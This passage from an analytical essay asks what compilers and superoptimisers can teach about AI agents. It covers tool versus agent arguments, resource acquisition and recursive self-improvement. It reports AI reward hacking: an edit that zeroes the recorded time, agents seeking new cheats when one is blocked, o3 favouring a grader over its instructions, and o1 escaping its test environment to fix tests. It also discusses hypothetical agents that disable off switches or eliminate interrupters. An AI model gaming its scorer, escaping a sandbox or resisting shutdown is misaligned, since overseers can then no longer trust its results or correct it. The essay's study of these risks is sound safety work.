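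A handwritten search would probably tamper with its measurements sometimes. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to run, and a search tries random edits and keeps whichever version has the lowest recorded time. One edit makes the program run in 8 seconds. Another leaves it as slow as before but changes the recorded time to 0. The search will keep the second edit if it finds it, and this requires no learning and no model of the clock.

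Learning might matter more for finding such an edit. If one random edit in ten million changes the recorded time, a search that could try 500,000 a second would need about 20 seconds on average to find one. An agent that gets only 50 attempts would almost never find one by luck. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how programmers write tests and timing code, so it may try more promising edits first.

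The other two differences also matter. Neither a compiler nor an agent could gain from code that merely passes the tests if it had to prove every rewrite correct. A long series of steps gives a system more chances to detect how it is being scored and to respond. Rogero reports that when developers block one way of cheating, agents often look for another. An ordinary compiler runs once and gets no feedback on how its output scored.

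### An experiment that could separate them

To isolate the effect of learning, we would have to hold these other differences fixed. We could give several systems the same slow programs, the same list of permitted edits and the same number of attempts. In half of the trials, the list would include edits to the recorded running time. This record would be a decoy inside a sealed test environment, and a second clock that the systems could not reach would measure the true time.

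The comparison should include at least three systems: a random search, a language model that has had no reinforcement learning, and the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The random search would supply the missing value, h(not learned, access). Comparing the random search with the model before reinforcement learning would show the effect of knowledge learned from text, and comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would show what the reward added. We could repeat these comparisons with proofs instead of tests, and with one attempt instead of many. Two settings each for access, checking and the number of attempts would give eight conditions per system, or 24 for the three systems.

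A random search can find the decoy just by running long enough, so we would need to record how soon each system edits it as well as how often. If the trained model edits the decoy on its first or second attempt, far sooner than chance would predict, something it learned must have led it there. We could also tell the models that only the true running time matters. A model that had only misunderstood the task should then leave the decoy alone.

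Some existing results cover parts of this design. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that o3 favoured a grading program over its human instructions when the two conflicted, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is evidence that training itself has an effect, because the study compares stages of one model's training rather than a model with a compiler. Another study found more reward hacking in models that had been through reinforcement learning, though the models compared may also differ in other ways.

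Evidence also suggests that access matters. Rogero finds general agreement that models hack less when developers make tests harder to exploit, which reduces the models' opportunity to hack but doesn't change what they have already learned. Both explanations therefore have some support. But these studies compare language models with one another, so they can't show how often a search program that has learned nothing would tamper if it had the same opportunity.

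## Which arguments from compilers to AI hold up?

Compilers show that a program can optimise very well without seeking anything for itself, so optimisation alone doesn't make software dangerous. We can't infer from this whether AI systems will turn out the same way, and people have used ordinary software to argue for both answers.

### Could capable AI be a tool like a compiler?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that it could. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. His example is Google Maps, but a compiler would serve as well:

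1. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no motive for tricking anybody.
2. Practically all existing software works like this, or people can easily set it up to do so.
3. A general AI would probably also score possible actions before taking any, so programmers could leave out the step that takes them.
4. Therefore a general AI can be a tool, and we should expect it to be one by default.

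According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool reports the calculation to a user while the agent carries out the action.

Drexler (2019) makes a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which very capable AI consists of many separate services that perform tasks for people. One service could develop new services, so rapid progress wouldn't require a single agent that improves itself.

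The second premise is doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car changes its fuel mix. Compilers support his point, since hardly anybody reads machine code before running it. Human review therefore can't be what makes a compiler's choices safe.

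Leaving out the action also doesn't settle how the tool should report its answer. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A system that picks whichever report leads to the best result might falsely tell the patient that death is certain. If the patient then ended their own life, the disease would be gone at no cost. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replies that a tool would tend to choose the answer separately from how to present it. Compilers do separate the two, since instruction selection ignores how a programmer will react to the code. But a compiler's designers could write down its objective and its constraint. A general planner would also need to work out what the user wants and predict the consequences of each plan, and Yudkowsky complains that Karnofsky's sketch leaves those parts unexplained.

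Even if such tools are possible, people may not keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will win on speed. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time a job needs, and the machine's share becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

> 1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

When h is a half, this stays below 2 however fast the machine becomes. The person may also make the result worse. Gwern reports that, from about 2007, human partners' mistakes increasingly decided chess games in which people played with computer help.

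Compilers have been under little pressure of this kind, because compilation already runs without human involvement. Suppose a programmer spends 54 minutes writing and checking a change, then waits 6 minutes for the compiler. An infinitely fast compiler would save only those 6 minutes. An agent that wrote the code, compiled it and corrected the errors could save much more. So the fact that compilers have remained tools for decades is weak evidence that other software will remain tools.

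Gwern also argues that agents learn better, since they can choose which data to gather and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent learns when to decline. The argument is also about performance, not safety. ACCLAIM is some evidence that agents learn better, since it got around a mistake in LLVM's cost model by measuring its options. But people sometimes prefer the less adaptive system, as LLVM's developers did when they froze the weights of their inlining network.

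Another reply is that developers may not get to choose. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The inlining network shows that this doesn't always happen, since training made it better at inlining calls and it still does nothing else. The tendency must depend on the task as well as the training. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that capable tools can exist, but not that we should expect them by default.

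### Which of the compiler's features keeps it safe?

Conversely, one can argue that compilers are safe because they have a fixed objective, work in a narrow domain, and stop after producing one output. Many learned agents have none of these features, so the compilers' good record is weak evidence that those agents are safe. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a parallel argument about present AI systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. It attributes much of the disagreement about AGI's dangers to the two sides describing different systems.

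To find out which feature matters, we need cases that have some features but not others. Here, a fixed objective is a written measure that the system itself applies, and a domain is narrow if the system's options and score are both limited to the task.

| System | Fixed objective | One output | Narrow domain | Could it gain by interfering with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
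| LLVM's inlining network | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that can disable its off switch | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Planner whose plans people carry out | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The inlining network has only the narrow domain, and that is enough. The agent with the off switch has a fixed objective, which is why it disables the switch.

The planner stops after producing a single document, but its score depends on what happens after people follow the plan. *Tools want to become agents* describes how this could go wrong when we ask a tool for the best way to achieve some goal with the money, energy and influence we have. The tool is also one of our resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act on our behalf. A compiler can't return that plan, because its only permitted outputs are programs that do what the source code specifies.

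So the argument seems to depend mostly on the compiler's narrow domain. Compiled code runs in banks, hospitals and power stations, but the compiler compares candidate versions of the code on narrow grounds. They are all supposed to behave in the same way, and the compiler scores them only on estimated resource use, so a candidate can't score better by changing something in a bank that runs the code.

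The other two features still help. A fixed objective is easier to inspect and correct, and stopping after one output removes the incentive to plan if nothing after that output affects the score. But neither feature protects us when the score depends on events in the wider world. The contrast therefore holds for agents with a broad choice of actions, but not for every learned system. For example, the compilers' record is quite informative about a neural network that replaces a compiler pass.

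### Would a stronger search start acquiring resources?

Even if narrowness protects us, a powerful enough search might find a way out of its domain. Bostrom argues that this could happen in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Skalse quotes at length. He considers a program sophisticated enough to plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The program judges these plans by an internal criterion, such as the chance of finding a good enough answer in the time allowed. More computers and fewer interruptions would raise that chance, so the program may find a plan that begins by acquiring computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it.

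The criterion can favour more hardware. Suppose a superoptimiser running on one computer has a 10% chance of finding a faster program within an hour. With ten computers searching independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

But STOKE can't select a plan to get nine more computers, because every candidate it evaluates is a sequence of instructions. Skalse's objection concerns this gap between searching and steering. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that the program evaluates plans involving the outside world and can predict their results, and that it or somebody else carries them out. Making the search faster doesn't meet any of these conditions. One commenter on Skalse's post adds that a superintelligent system might contain a search procedure with no access to the rest of the system's information about the world.

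Goal-directed behaviour could also come from the candidates themselves. Another commenter in that discussion points out that evaluating a candidate can mean running it. A simple search over all possible programs might therefore run one that steers, even though the search itself doesn't. STOKE's candidates are unlikely to do this because they are short and contain no loops.

Evan Hubinger, first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", accepts that a search optimiser won't generally turn itself into a steering optimiser. But he replied to Skalse that a training procedure can make the change from outside the program, and he thinks many systems will become search optimisers early in training and steering optimisers later. This fills Skalse's gap for trained systems if steering improves the training score. Steering couldn't improve the inlining network's score, but it could improve the score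 of a language model that can edit the files recording its own results.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described a hypothetical program that nobody asks to act. It learns to predict hidden pieces of a fixed set of data. If it knew enough about the world, it might work out that it was an AI and guess what kind of computer it was running on. It might then conclude that its own operations could affect its data through an unintended route, such as radio signals from the circuits. Depending on how it made predictions, it could start choosing them for their effects.

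Whether a program that predicts words is steering depends on how it chooses its predictions. Suppose the hidden word is A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%, but predicting B would set off events that made B correct 90% of the time. If the program picks the more likely word, ignoring the effects of its prediction, it predicts A. If it instead picks the prediction most likely to be correct once made, it predicts B, and only in this case is it steering.

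Influencing an outcome isn't enough to count as steering it. Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts because drivers follow its directions, and Gwern notes that people regularly blame navigation apps for making some areas worse. To steer traffic, it would have to compare possible forecasts by what would happen after it issued each one. Byrnes says he is not very confident about his case. If the data is already stored, the program would also need a physical way to change the data or the record of it.

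No compiler is known to have tried to acquire hardware, but this is weak evidence against Bostrom, because his passage is about far more sophisticated software. Yudkowsky didn't expect compilers to do this either. In 2008 he used them as an example of software whose self-improvement soon stops. In the discussion of Skalse's post, the commenter who comes closest to calling compilers dangerous thinks that every solver is a steering optimiser behind guardrails.

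Asking for demonstrations is still reasonable. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends a custom from computer security, where researchers earn credit for a flaw only after producing a proof of concept, a working example of an attack. The post's hypothetical example is somebody in the 1980s who worries that programs written in C could let an attacker overwrite memory. The worrier is right about the danger but guesses that the attacker would overwrite the program's instructions, so the developer makes those read-only. The attack that works instead overwrites the address to which the program will return after finishing a function, which redirects it to the attacker's code. Someone who had built a working example would have found this out.

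Byrnes's predictor is still speculative, with a danger and a possible mechanism but no working example. There is stronger evidence that agents tamper with their scorers, since METR and others have recorded models doing it on coding tasks. But those models had access to files and commands from the start, so these cases don't show that a strong search can escape from a domain as narrow as a compiler's.

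### Why a compiler that compiles itself gains only once

An optimising compiler can compile its own source code to make itself faster, and the faster compiler can then compile itself again. Yudkowsky used this example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself explosively (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He argued that an explosion requires improvements that make the system better at finding further improvements. Recompiling makes the compiler faster but no better at finding improvements, so it gains speed once and then stops improving.

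Suppose we build a compiler with optimisation switched off, and this slow version takes ten minutes to compile the compiler's own source code. The result is an optimised compiler that does the same job in five minutes. If we use that one to compile the source again, we get an identical copy, which is no faster. To keep programs correct, the compiler must preserve their observable behaviour, and a compiler's observable behaviour includes the code it produces. So compiling its own source can't make the compiler produce better code.

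Yudkowsky noticed an exception. If the compiler searches until a time limit, a faster version gets through more of the search and may find further improvements. Let the unoptimised compiler have a speed of 1, and suppose that the improvement found in each round is proportional to the current speed:

> next speed = 1 + k × current speed

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
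| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | None |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | None |

The first row is Yudkowsky's own example. For any k below 1, the speed can't exceed 1/(1 − k). He calls the proportional rule unrealistic, and for a superoptimiser it greatly overestimates the gains. With 50 possible instructions for each position, checking sequences one instruction longer takes about 50 times as long, so a superoptimiser running twice as fast usually finds nothing new.

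Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the self-compiling compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If they reinvested the interest, it would earn interest of its own. To distinguish a one-off gain from a compounding one, he suggests adding some money from outside and checking whether earnings then grow faster. We can run the same test on a compiler by moving it to a computer 100 times as fast. If the compiler has no time limit, it finishes sooner but produces the same code.

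Yudkowsky's example of strong feedback is a team of chip designers who are themselves simulated on the chips they design. If they need 18 months of their own time to double the speed of the chips, the first doubling takes 18 months of ordinary time, the second nine and the third four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. He says this is not a realistic forecast and that physical limits would interrupt the series.

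Hanson objected that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth speeding up, and that which AIs would have the stronger kind of feedback is an open question. He also thought the model left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs wouldn't take off, since a loop can stall for a very long time if its current improvements don't lead to further ones. The remaining disagreement is about how large k is for a particular system, which can't be determined from the compiler example.

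A compiler stops improving itself mainly because it has to keep producing the same output. A system that can change its own search method doesn't have that constraint, but it can still run out of improvements. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, solved problems using rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the ones it used for making revisions. It won a championship in a war game about space fleets, but its improvements to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky attributes this to Eurisko's lack of the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also analyses limits on computation that would restrict self-improvement.

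It also matters whether an improvement feeds back into whatever produced it. In the Magellan experiment, a language model wrote better inlining rules for LLVM, but the rules did not improve the language model. If a model sped up the software that trains its successors, and those successors were better at speeding it up further, each improvement would help produce the next. How far this went would depend on how much of the progress came from faster software and how much from chips, data or human judgement.

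Karnofsky adds that a closed loop needn't produce an agent, since people could run a self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and take out a new tool at the end. That seems possible, but somebody must set the number of rounds and the system must be unable to change it. A compiler without a time limit needs neither precaution, because a second round brings no further improvement.
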